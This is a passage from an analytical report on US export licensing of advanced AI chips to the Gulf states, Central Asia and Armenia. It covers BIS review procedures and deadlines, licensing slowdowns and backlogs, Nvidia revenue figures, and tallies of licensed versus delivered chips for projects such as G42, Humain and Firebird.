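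When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The committee's chair, a civil servant at Commerce, usually decides after hearing from all four departments. A department that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where political appointees vote. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the president.

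The deadlines for these stages add up to the overall limit of 90 calendar days:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial processing by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal to the Advisory Committee | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal to the Review Board | 5 | 74 |
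| Review Board vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

If the departments agree about the Abu Dhabi sale, BIS should therefore have their recommendations within 39 days. Few cases reach the later stages. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, wrote in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that the committee traditionally received about 1 percent of applications. Departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions. Kim also described a surge of disputes after BIS issued new rules on Huawei and other Chinese companies without making clear which sales officials should approve. New controls on AI chips could easily have had the same effect.

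### What stops the clock

An exporter can wait much longer than 90 days without BIS missing the limit, because the bureau does not count time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions. It also excludes time when American officials are checking the buyer abroad, or when the State Department is asking the buyer's government for assurances about how the goods will be used. An application for a large data center in the Gulf could involve all of these steps.

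Some of the pauses have their own deadlines. Once officials decide they need a foreign government's assurances, they have five days to send the request to the Secretary of State, who then has ten days to approach that government. The foreign government has no such deadline for its answer.

A general review of US policy toward a region is not among the listed reasons for stopping the 90-day count. Officials who want time for such a review can still ask the applicant more questions. They can also return an application that has serious deficiencies, and the count restarts when the exporter resubmits it. If BIS misses the 90-day limit, the exporter does not get a license by default under Part 750.

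### Refusals and license conditions

BIS must tell an applicant in writing when it intends to deny a license. The notice gives the legal basis for the decision, any changes that might lead BIS to reconsider and, as far as national security allows, the specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. While an application is pending without such a notice, the applicant has no decision to respond to or appeal.

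A license covers only the products, uses and parties described in the application. It limits the number of chips and their total value, though the exporter can usually exceed the value by up to 10 percent if prices change. Most licenses last four years. BIS can revoke a license without notice, and can order the return of a shipment already on its way. If the applicant misrepresented or concealed an important fact, the license is void from the day BIS issued it.

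Officials can add conditions to a license, such as regular reports from the buyer or limits on moving the chips between approved users. The exporter must pass these conditions on to the companies they concern and, if the license requires it, get written confirmation of receipt. For a data center, the conditions can matter as much as the approval because they may determine who can use the chips for years after delivery.

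The conditions on past shipments also end early if BIS later drops the license requirement for the same product and destination. A change in the country lists could therefore release a Gulf data center from security terms that officials had negotiated with its owner, although the general export rules would still apply to the chips.

### Presumptions of approval and denial

Section 742.6(b)(10) contains the presumptions officials start from when they judge an application. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set a presumption of approval for destinations in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, unless they were also in the arms embargo group D:5. It set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and for any buyer based in those places or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were to be delivered.

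Of the 45 destinations on the 2023 list, 22 therefore had a presumption of approval, including all six Gulf states and all of Central Asia. The other 23 had a presumption of denial. The Emirati cloud company in the example would have a presumption of approval. A Chinese company's subsidiary in the same building would face a presumption of denial, as would an American company that wanted the chips for its own office in Shanghai.

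The presumption of approval did not guarantee a license. BIS wrote that officials would "generally" apply it to applications for the favored destinations, and they could still refuse a suspicious buyer or attach conditions. But the only exception BIS named was for buyers based in Macau or a D:5 country. It did not say that a large order would face a different standard, or that approval would depend on an agreement with the buyer's government. A seller who read the rule in late 2023 would have expected officials to check the Abu Dhabi buyer and approve the sale if they found nothing wrong.

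### Later changes to the standards

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a limit on quantity. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, which shows the text in force in June 2026, gives most countries outside the closest allies and the embargoed group an allocation of 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Officials were to presume approval up to the allocation and refuse applications beyond it, though an agreement between governments could double it. The 2,000 H100s in the example would have used about 4 percent of the Emirates' allocation.

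BIS never enforced the allocations, but the standard in the regulations for exports to the Gulf still included these national limits until November 2026. BIS guidance in May 2026 explained which sales still needed a license, but not how officials would judge them.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the allocations, it did not announce a different standard for the Gulf or Central Asia in its summary of the new rule, so the 2023 presumption of approval probably applies there again. The presumption now matters less in the Emirates, because the recipients that BIS approved in July 2026 do not need individual licenses.

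The standard for China has changed more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter has to show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer. It can ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

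This easier standard applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s delivered to Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Abu Dhabi still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. Some potential sales never appear in the licensing figures because the seller sees no point in applying for a license.

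### The slowdown of 2024

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that US officials had slowed licenses for large shipments of AI accelerators to the Middle East. People familiar with the matter said the officials were conducting a national security review of AI development in the region. In the preceding weeks, officials had delayed some applications and left others unanswered. One source said these included proposed sales to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

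The sources did not know how long the review would last. They also said there was no concrete definition of a large shipment, so the server maker in the example could not have known whether 2,000 H100s counted as large.

Officials wanted time to develop a strategy for the use of advanced chips abroad. According to some of the sources, this included negotiating who would manage and guard the data centers used to train AI models, partly because officials were concerned that Chinese companies could use them remotely. A license could set such conditions for one shipment, but several governments and companies were planning data centers at the same time, and US officials had not decided what terms they wanted from all of them.

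The Commerce Department replied that its highest priority was "protecting national security". It said that it and other agencies extensively checked applications for the most advanced technologies, and that it remained committed to working with partners in the Middle East. It did not say whether it had slowed the licenses. The accelerator makers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras declined to comment.

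The report relies on unnamed sources, but several people described the slowdown and the department did not dispute it. Their account is also consistent with a visit that month by Thea Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export licensing, to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait as part of the discussions. The report is weaker evidence that BIS broke its own time limits, because some of the applications may have been less than 90 days old, and questions to applicants or foreign governments could have paused the time limit for others.

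In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered an alternative to case-by-case licensing in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). A data center outside the D:5 countries could apply once, and if it was approved, exporters could send it covered chips without individual licenses. According to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), each shipment had to match the products, name and address in the approval. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS could require detailed information about the center's customers and security, and that the host government had to promise that the technology would be safe. Friedland (2024), writing in a Georgetown University newsletter, noted that operators also had to accept inspections and reporting requirements. This process let officials settle in one review the questions that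 were holding up separate orders. The program seems to have had little or no use, since there is no clear public record of BIS approving a data center under it. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created two new types of approval for data center operators, which a government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), called universal and national validated end users.

By October 2024, Friedland noted, Bloomberg was also reporting that the administration was considering national caps on chip exports, particularly to the Gulf. The allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule, issued three months later, were the first published limits on how many chips a country could receive, but they came eight months after the slowdown was reported.

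### The backlog of 2025 and 2026

The next slowdown began when a new administration took office in January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) quoted an internal message from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group. Its sources said BIS had not imposed a formal hold. But the bureau's acting head had asked to review licenses and procedures to make sure they matched the new administration's policy, and licensing officers had put some applications in "hold" status. The association expected processing to return gradually to normal.

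Later reporting described a broader stop. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (Bloomberg, 10 April 2026, reprinted by Transport Topics) cites a source who said that officers had been told to suspend all license processing. Bloomberg also examined photographs of an officer's written procedures, which showed that the suspension was in effect in March 2025. This is better evidence than the association's secondhand assurance about a formal hold.

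Reuters reported later in 2025 that the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Nvidia was waiting for licenses to sell H20s to China, while other exporters faced delays for chipmaking equipment and for radar and sonar bound for Latin America. Staff blamed vacancies, retirements of experienced officials and the management of Jeffrey Kessler, who took charge of BIS in March and reportedly told them to limit their contact with companies.

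According to Bloomberg, BIS lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, between 2024 and April 2026. The division that writes the rules and handles licenses lost nearly a fifth of its 218 people, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. BIS's budget rose 23 percent for 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

Bloomberg's sources also said Kessler insisted on the power to review and block nearly every license, although the bureau handled more than a hundred a day and earlier heads had rarely intervened. When companies complained about delays, he told them to call him to get a license approved. The sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often wanted the final say too. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that closer control had caused a backlog. A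 White House spokesman defended the stricter approach and said the days of "rubberstamping" were over.

### What the processing times cover

The most widely repeated comparison, between 76 days and 38 days, uses figures that are two years apart and cover different groups of applications. The Semiconductor Industry Association used its members' data to calculate the 76-day average, which covers exports of both older and advanced chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025. The 38-day figure is BIS's average for all applications in fiscal 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* compares them as if they measured the same thing.

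| Figure | Exports covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days on average | All license applications | Fiscal 2023 |
| 85 percent approved, of nearly 38,000 | All license applications | Fiscal 2023 |
| 76 days on average | Older and advanced chips for allies | First half of 2025 |
| About 25 percent fewer licenses processed | All industries | 2025 |
| 15 percent fewer applications | All industries | 2024 to 2025 |

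None of these figures covers only AI accelerators or only the Gulf. The 76-day average may not represent ordinary chip sales to allies. The person familiar with BIS said such sales need a license only if the product could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a restricted list, and officials would take longer over those cases.

The same person attributed the fall in licenses processed to the drop in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. The arithmetic is plausible, since BIS's output would fall by about a quarter if it received 15 percent fewer applications and did no licensing for 43 days. But the shutdown began in October, so it cannot explain the long waits in the first half of the year or the backlog that Reuters reported.

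There is little newer evidence, and most of it concerns China. A survey by the US-China Business Council in August 2026 found long delays for exports to China. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid 2026) reported that 82 percent of the affected firms said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, and the survey covers industrial goods as well as technology. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), a November analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the Commerce Department was still engaging less with industry while it concentrated on enforcement. As of April 2026, BIS had not published its annual reports for 2024 or 2025, which would normally provide an official average.

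### Leverage or unannounced refusal

US officials had a reasonable case for delaying the largest Gulf orders in 2024. A buyer that needs American accelerators has a strong incentive to accept inspections, guards and limits on its customers before the chips are delivered. Once the chips are running in Abu Dhabi, BIS can revoke a license or threaten to block future shipments, but it cannot easily recover them. If officials had approved the first large orders quickly, they would have given up much of their bargaining power before deciding how to use it.

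Bloomberg reported that senior officials and companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had promised to keep Chinese supply chains separate or give up Chinese technology if Washington asked. Export licenses were also a major part of the negotiations over Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. G42's decision to phase out Chinese equipment suggests that the license requirement gave Washington leverage. But the decision came months before the reported slowdown, so it is not evidence that leaving applications unanswered added to that leverage.

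The main objection is that BIS had publicly told exporters to expect approval, and officials then held back a whole class of orders without announcing a change. Kim wrote that export control officials had long followed the principle that a department unhappy with the outcome under existing rules should get the rules changed, not decide individual applications against them. BIS could have done this quickly by announcing that orders above a certain size would get case-by-case review.

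If BIS had published a size threshold, buyers could have split their orders to stay below it. But secrecy weakened US leverage, because a buyer can make concessions only if it knows what officials want. Gulf governments could ask Kendler, but a private company in Qatar with an unanswered application may not have known whether its order was too large, whether a smaller one would succeed or what security terms to offer. If BIS had formally proposed to refuse the license, the company would have received at least some of this information and a chance to respond.

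The pause is therefore easier to justify for the huge state-backed projects than for other buyers, and harder to justify if it lasts many months rather than a few weeks. A long delay has the same result as a refusal for a company that loses its financing or its place in the queue for chips while it waits.

The 2025 backlog is much harder to defend as leverage, because it delayed radar for Latin America and chips for Canada as well as accelerators, and buyers could not shorten the wait by improving their security. Kessler's reported advice to call him also favored companies important enough to reach him.

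Washington continued to bargain over individual Gulf licenses during this period, partly to secure investment at home. According to Tom's Hardware, the licenses that Nvidia and Cerebras received in 2025 for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia required dollar-for-dollar matching investment in the United States, and officials had to negotiate each case separately. The investment requirement may benefit the American economy, but it does nothing to keep the chips from Chinese users.

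More detailed statistics would make it easier to tell whether a delayed application is being carefully reviewed or is in effect being refused. A commenter on the October 2022 rule asked BIS to include in any licensing data it released the applications that were pending, returned without a decision, or subject to a notice of intent to deny, as well as licenses issued with restrictive conditions. The 85 percent approval rate for 2023 does not separate these groups, and an unanswered application does not count as a denial, however long the exporter waits.

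## What happened to sales and shipments

Nvidia's data center revenue kept growing after the October 2023 rule took effect. The company did not publish its sales to the Gulf or Central Asia, so its accounts cannot show how much business it lost there because of the license requirement. By late 2026, US officials had approved up to 115,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips for the Emirati company G42, the Saudi company Humain and a project in Kazakhstan, and more for Microsoft. Much less is public about how many of these chips had arrived.

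### Nvidia's revenue before and after the rule

BIS sent Nvidia its letter about the Middle East during the quarter that ended on 30 July 2023. Reuters reported that countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan accounted for about 13.9 percent of Nvidia's sales that quarter, or roughly $1.9 billion. This group included Germany, Japan and many others, and Nvidia gave no figure for the Middle East.

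The table compares that quarter with the next two, using an earnings release from Nvidia (2023) and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data center revenue | Share from restricted markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2023 | $13.5 billion | About $10.3 billion | No figure for the Middle East |
| 29 October 2023 | $18.1 billion | $14.5 billion | China and other affected destinations: about 20 to 25 percent of data center revenue in recent quarters |
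| 28 January 2024 | $22.1 billion | $18.4 billion | China alone: a mid-single-digit percentage of data center revenue |

The October quarter was almost over when BIS brought the rule into force early for Nvidia's main data center products, so the January quarter was the first full one under the new controls.

In November 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the affected destinations had contributed 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue, a share that would have been worth $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion in the October quarter. The company expected sales to those destinations to "decline significantly" in the following quarter (King 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*), but believed that growth in other regions would more than make up for the decline.

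That forecast proved correct for the company as a whole. Data center revenue rose by $3.9 billion, even though China's share of it fell to a mid-single-digit percentage. A 5 percent share would have been about $900 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in February 2024 that the US government had not granted the company a license to ship restricted products to China. Nvidia had started shipping chips to China that did not need a license.

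Lim (2024), in *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*, compared the new share with an earlier one of up to a quarter, as if both covered only China. The earlier figure also included the other destinations under the rule, including the Gulf states, Central Asia and Vietnam, so the comparison overstates China's decline by those countries' share.

### Why the accounts do not show the Gulf

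Nvidia reported a combined figure for China and the other destinations in November, and a figure for China alone in February. It gave no separate figure for the Gulf or Central Asia in either month, so nobody can calculate the change in sales there.

Outsiders also can't estimate Nvidia's sales to the Gulf by subtraction, because the range of 20 to 25 percent is too wide. Five percentage points of the October quarter's data center revenue is about $725 million, enough to buy about 24,000 H100s at a typical reported price of $30,000 each. Sales to the Gulf could have been anywhere from almost nothing to several hundred million dollars, and Nvidia's statement would still have been accurate.

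Nvidia's figures by country also don't necessarily show where its products ended up, because the company assigned each sale to the place where it billed the customer. If a server maker in Taiwan bought accelerators, built them into machines and sent the machines to Riyadh, Nvidia might record the sale under Taiwan. If an American cloud company bought them for its own data center in Abu Dhabi, Nvidia might record the sale under the United States. The value of Nvidia products that reached the Gulf could therefore have exceeded even the $1.9 billion reported for "other countries."

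The chip shortage also hid the loss. Demand was so far ahead of supply that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company had to "allocate fairly". If Nvidia could not send 1,000 H100s to Abu Dhabi, it could sell them to a cloud company in Virginia for about the same price. Its revenue would stay about the same, even though the buyer in Abu Dhabi might be delayed by a year.

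Other figures in the accounts fit this explanation. Large cloud providers supplied more than half of data center revenue in the January quarter, so Nvidia had big customers ready to take more chips. Its gross margin rose from 74 to 76 percent, which suggests that it did not have to cut prices to find other buyers, although cheaper components also helped the margin.

Nvidia probably did not replace every lost sale immediately. Kress said Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter would have been higher without the new rules on shipments to China, but she gave no similar estimate for the Gulf. Some of the chips Nvidia had made for Chinese customers had slower links and may have been harder to sell elsewhere.

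### Counting chips at four stages

Because the accounts contain so little information, the best evidence comes from the projects. Reports about them often mix up the numbers of chips announced, licensed, shipped and running. Announced chips are part of a plan that a company or government has made public, though it may not yet have the money, electricity or permission. Licensed chips are those that US officials have allowed to be exported, usually up to a maximum number. Shipped chips have reached the country, and running chips are in service at a data center.

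The units differ as well. Microsoft counts in "A100 equivalents", which express the power of newer chips as a number of A100s. By total processing performance, one Blackwell B200 equals about seven A100s. The Commerce Department has used Nvidia's GB300, which is ambiguous because Nvidia uses the name for a module that combines two accelerators with an ordinary processor. Data center companies often give only the electricity supply in megawatts.

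### The United Arab Emirates

Microsoft supplied the first large, publicly documented group of licensed chips in the Emirates. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and a binding security agreement between the two companies. Microsoft said in a November 2025 blog post that the companies wrote the agreement in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. The agreement covers cybersecurity, the physical security of sites, export controls, data protection and checks on customers.

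Microsoft said it was one of the few companies to get licenses from the Biden administration for the Emirates. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* dates the approvals to 2024. Officials delayed large Gulf orders for part of that year, but they evidently did not hold back every sale all year.

Under those licenses, Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates by November 2025, with a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. The actual number of chips was smaller, and would have been about 6,800 if they had all been H100s.

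In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time as GB300s. Fortune (2025) reported this as "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", but if one Blackwell chip counts as seven A100s, the license covered about 8,600 chips, possibly fewer because the GB300 is newer and faster than the B200. Microsoft did not explain its conversion or say how many GB300s had arrived. It said it was using its accelerators in the country to run its own AI models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so at least some of the earlier chips were in service.

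Microsoft expected to have spent $4.6 billion on data centers in the Emirates between 2023 and the end of 2025, and planned to spend another $5.5 billion by the end of 2029. Both amounts are part of a $15.2 billion total that also includes its investment in G42 and local running costs.

G42 waited longer for a large approval of its own. In early November 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a reporter he thought direct access to the most advanced American chips would be "part of G42's future". On 19 November, the Commerce Department announced approvals for G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the quantity as the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, confirmed that this limit applied to each company. G42's license allowed about four times as much computing power as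 Microsoft's September license.

G42's plans were much larger. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with several American companies. Humain's recent plans include about 3 kilowatts of capacity per accelerator. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, roughly half of Stargate's first 200-megawatt phase.

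The quantity in the license mattered less after 10 July 2026, when G42 became one of the approved recipients that no longer needed individual licenses in the Emirates. The Federal Register rule sets no maximum quantity for these recipients. This makes shipments easier, but BIS no longer has to approve a quantity for G42, so outsiders lose one of the few public figures they could follow.

At the end of October 2026, Stargate's first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Neither the 2025 approval nor the 2026 rule shows how many chips G42 has received.

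### Saudi Arabia

Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, said on 19 November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock 2026). Hours later, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000, about 6 percent of that number. The same week, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain that would also use Nvidia chips.

Almost a year later, Humain and Nvidia presented a smaller program of about 27,000 accelerators and up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that the first Blackwell systems would come in the last quarter of 2026 and newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. The program has fewer chips than the 35,000 that Washington approved. However, Rubin chips are more powerful than GB300s, so each may count as more than one, and Humain may need further approval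 for them.

Humain's financing suggests an even smaller first step. On 8 November 2026, it signed two loans with a Saudi infrastructure fund, worth a combined maximum of $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million would pay for accelerators needing about 25 megawatts. At the ratio in Humain's October plan, that is roughly 8,000 chips. The rest would pay for substations and power lines able to support up to 1 gigawatt.

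Nexithon Technologies argues that Saudi Arabia lacks timely power connections more than it lacks chip deals. If so, the license requirement was not the only thing delaying Humain in late 2026, since a company with permission to import 35,000 chips cannot use them without power. Licensing may still have mattered earlier, because developers may put off building a data center until they know they can get chips for it.

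AMD has gone further than Nvidia in showing that its chips are working in Saudi Arabia. At the end of August 2026, AMD, the networking company Cisco and Humain announced that a system with AMD's MI355X accelerators was operating there. It was serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach up to 1 gigawatt in total by 2030. The number of chips in the first system and the size of its license remain unclear.

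### Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Armenia

Kazakhstan had a small number of advanced accelerators before it announced its largest project. It launched a supercomputer with Nvidia H200s in 2025, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. By October 2026, Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest telephone company, had installed 400 H200s and 480 newer B300s in Astana and Almaty, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an Nvidia blog post. Kazakhtelecom planned to add more than 2,000 accelerators at two other sites.

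Exporting either the H200 or the B300 to Kazakhstan requires a license, so BIS must have approved these deliveries unless an exception applied. The figure of 880 counts only delivered chips, so it can't be used to work out how long the applications took or how many chips officials refused.

In June 2026 Kazakhstan's government signed agreements with Firebird, an American data center company backed by Nvidia. The agreements were worth up to $10 billion, according to Stan (2026), *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*. The prime minister's office said the investment would pay for 100,000 accelerators and expected the project to earn at least $3 billion a year from exports.

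The US government had licensed 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips for Firebird's Kazakh project by October 2026, according to ServerNews. That is less than half of what Kazakhstan announced but about 50 times as many chips as Kazakhtelecom had installed. Firebird and Kazakhtelecom did not plan to start commercial service until the third quarter of 2027. DKNews' *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure* describes their site at Ekibastuz as a 125-megawatt campus under development.

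Uzbekistan has been subject to the same requirement as Kazakhstan since October 2023, but comparable numbers for it have not yet been established at any of the four stages. The missing numbers do not mean that it ordered or received nothing.

Armenia is in the Caucasus, not Central Asia, but the 2023 rule covered it because, like Kazakhstan, it was in Country Group D:1. Firebird opened a 15-megawatt data center in the Armenian town of Hrazdan in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical*, argued that the license mattered more than the number of chips, and noted that a Kazakh minister attended the opening. Firebird planned to build a regional business, starting with the Armenian site.

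Nvidia's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia* gives a goal of more than 70,000 accelerators and 300 megawatts by the end of 2027. At the power per chip these figures imply, the first 15 megawatts would support about 3,500 chips. At Humain's power per chip, they would support about 4,800. By either estimate, Armenia's first site would be several times larger than Kazakhtelecom's installations, though Kazakhstan is a much bigger country.

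### Approvals and deliveries compared

The table lists the four stages separately for each project as of late November 2026. "No figure" means the quantity has not been established, not that it is zero.

| Project | Announced | Licensed | Shipped | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Microsoft, licenses of 2024 | No figure | At least 21,500 A100 equivalents, 2024 | 21,500 A100 equivalents by November 2025 | In use by November 2025; no figure |
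| UAE: Microsoft, licenses of 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents, November 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents, September 2025 | No figure | No figure |
| UAE: G42 | 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE, May 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, November 2025; no individual license needed since July 2026 | No figure | No figure; first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain, Nvidia chips | 600,000, November 2025; program for about 27,000, October 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, November 2025 | No figure | No figure; new program due to start in late 2026 |
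| Saudi Arabia: Humain, AMD chips | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | No figure | Some by August 2026; no figure | In service, August 2026; no figure |
| Kazakhstan: Kazakhtelecom | More than 2,000 additional chips, October 2026 | No figure | 880 by October 2026 | 880 installed; number in use unclear |
| Kazakhstan: Firebird | 100,000, June 2026 | 45,000 by October 2026 | No figure | Service due in third quarter of 2027 |
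| Armenia: Firebird | More than 70,000 by end of 2027 | License granted; no figure | Enough for 15 megawatts by August 2026; no figure | 15 megawatts, August 2026 |
| Uzbekistan | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The known licenses add up to roughly 900,000 A100 equivalents, counting each Blackwell chip as seven A100s. Deliveries with published quantities come to about 26,000, or 3 percent of that total. The actual share could be higher, because Firebird's Armenian site alone could roughly double the delivered amount, and G42 may have received thousands of chips without publishing a number. Still, the gap is large enough to show that total approvals are a poor measure of the computing power already in these countries.

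This is partly because the three licenses that make up most of the total date from November 2025 or later, and a large data center needs buildings, cooling and power before the chips can run. For most of these projects, it is impossible to tell a licensing delay from a construction delay.

A country can also host a large cluster but have limited access to it, because much of the capacity may go to foreign customers. Firebird reserved 20 percent of its Armenian capacity for local users and planned to sell the rest to foreign companies, including the American AI company Perplexity, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026). Humain planned 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

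### What Washington asked for in return

US officials used licenses to obtain security commitments, and this use came closest to the purpose of the 2023 rule. Microsoft had to meet cybersecurity and national security conditions for its first licenses, and it described the safeguards for the 2025 licenses as updated and stringent. Its agreement with G42 committed both companies to standards for data centers and customers, which gave officials a more lasting assurance than a promise about one shipment.

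The November 2025 approvals were also conditional on G42 and Humain meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance. But Pietsch reported that, on the day of the announcement, BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements. Officials may have announced the approvals before finishing the terms, or they may have had only implementation left to discuss. The department did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were or whether the companies have complied.

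The Emirati licenses of 2025 also reportedly required matching investment in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the need for individual licenses in July 2026. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), said the Emirates had reaffirmed its commitment to match investments in American AI infrastructure. The announcement presented this pledge and the easier access to chips as parts of the same agreement, but did not call the pledge a legal condition for each shipment.

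The Emirati government made a similar connection. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, welcomed the approval for G42, then listed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy, chip factories and minerals. The Commerce Department linked the approvals to partnership agreements with both Gulf governments and to "continued American AI dominance", according to the fuller text in Air Freight News' *Statement on UAE and Saudi chip exports* (2025). Soliman (2026), in the Middle East Institute memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, called the broader approach "Compute Diplomacy".

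By 2026 officials were also linking chips to war and peace. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the July rule as a reward for Emirati support against Iran, which is partly right. BIS cited that support as a reason for improving the country's general export status, but it based the chip approvals on the AI agreement of May 2025, which came before the war. The war probably affected the timing and generosity of the package more than the decision to sell chips to the Emirates.

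*The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American negotiators offered expanded approvals for AI chips as an inducement in the peace deal between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They could make this offer only because the 2023 rule, then less than three years old, required a license for Armenia.

Bargaining over licenses can win better security terms, but it also gives officials reasons to approve a sale that are unrelated to the buyer's security. If a license is part of a peace agreement or an investment deal, refusing it over a security problem could damage the larger agreement. Bargaining also favors governments that have something Washington wants, such as the Emirates' money and military cooperation or Armenia's role in a peace deal. A private company in Jordan or Bahrain might run a secure data center and still have much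 less influence.

In the July 2026 rule, BIS said it intended to favorably review applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, but gave no specific reason for singling it out. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a firm linked to President Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The investment does not prove that MGX bought better treatment, but the lack of a published reason invites suspicion because the public cannot check whether BIS had security or policy grounds.

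Some members of Congress want tighter limits on the administration's discretion. In November 2026, after Huang's departure from Nvidia, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and Representative John Moolenaar called for including chip controls in the annual defense bill. Hancock reported that Gulf governments feared the upheaval at Nvidia would make Washington more reluctant to approve exports. Soliman told Hancock he expected the existing deals to survive because they are based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and to checks on where its chips end up.

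## Whether the requirement reduced diversion to China

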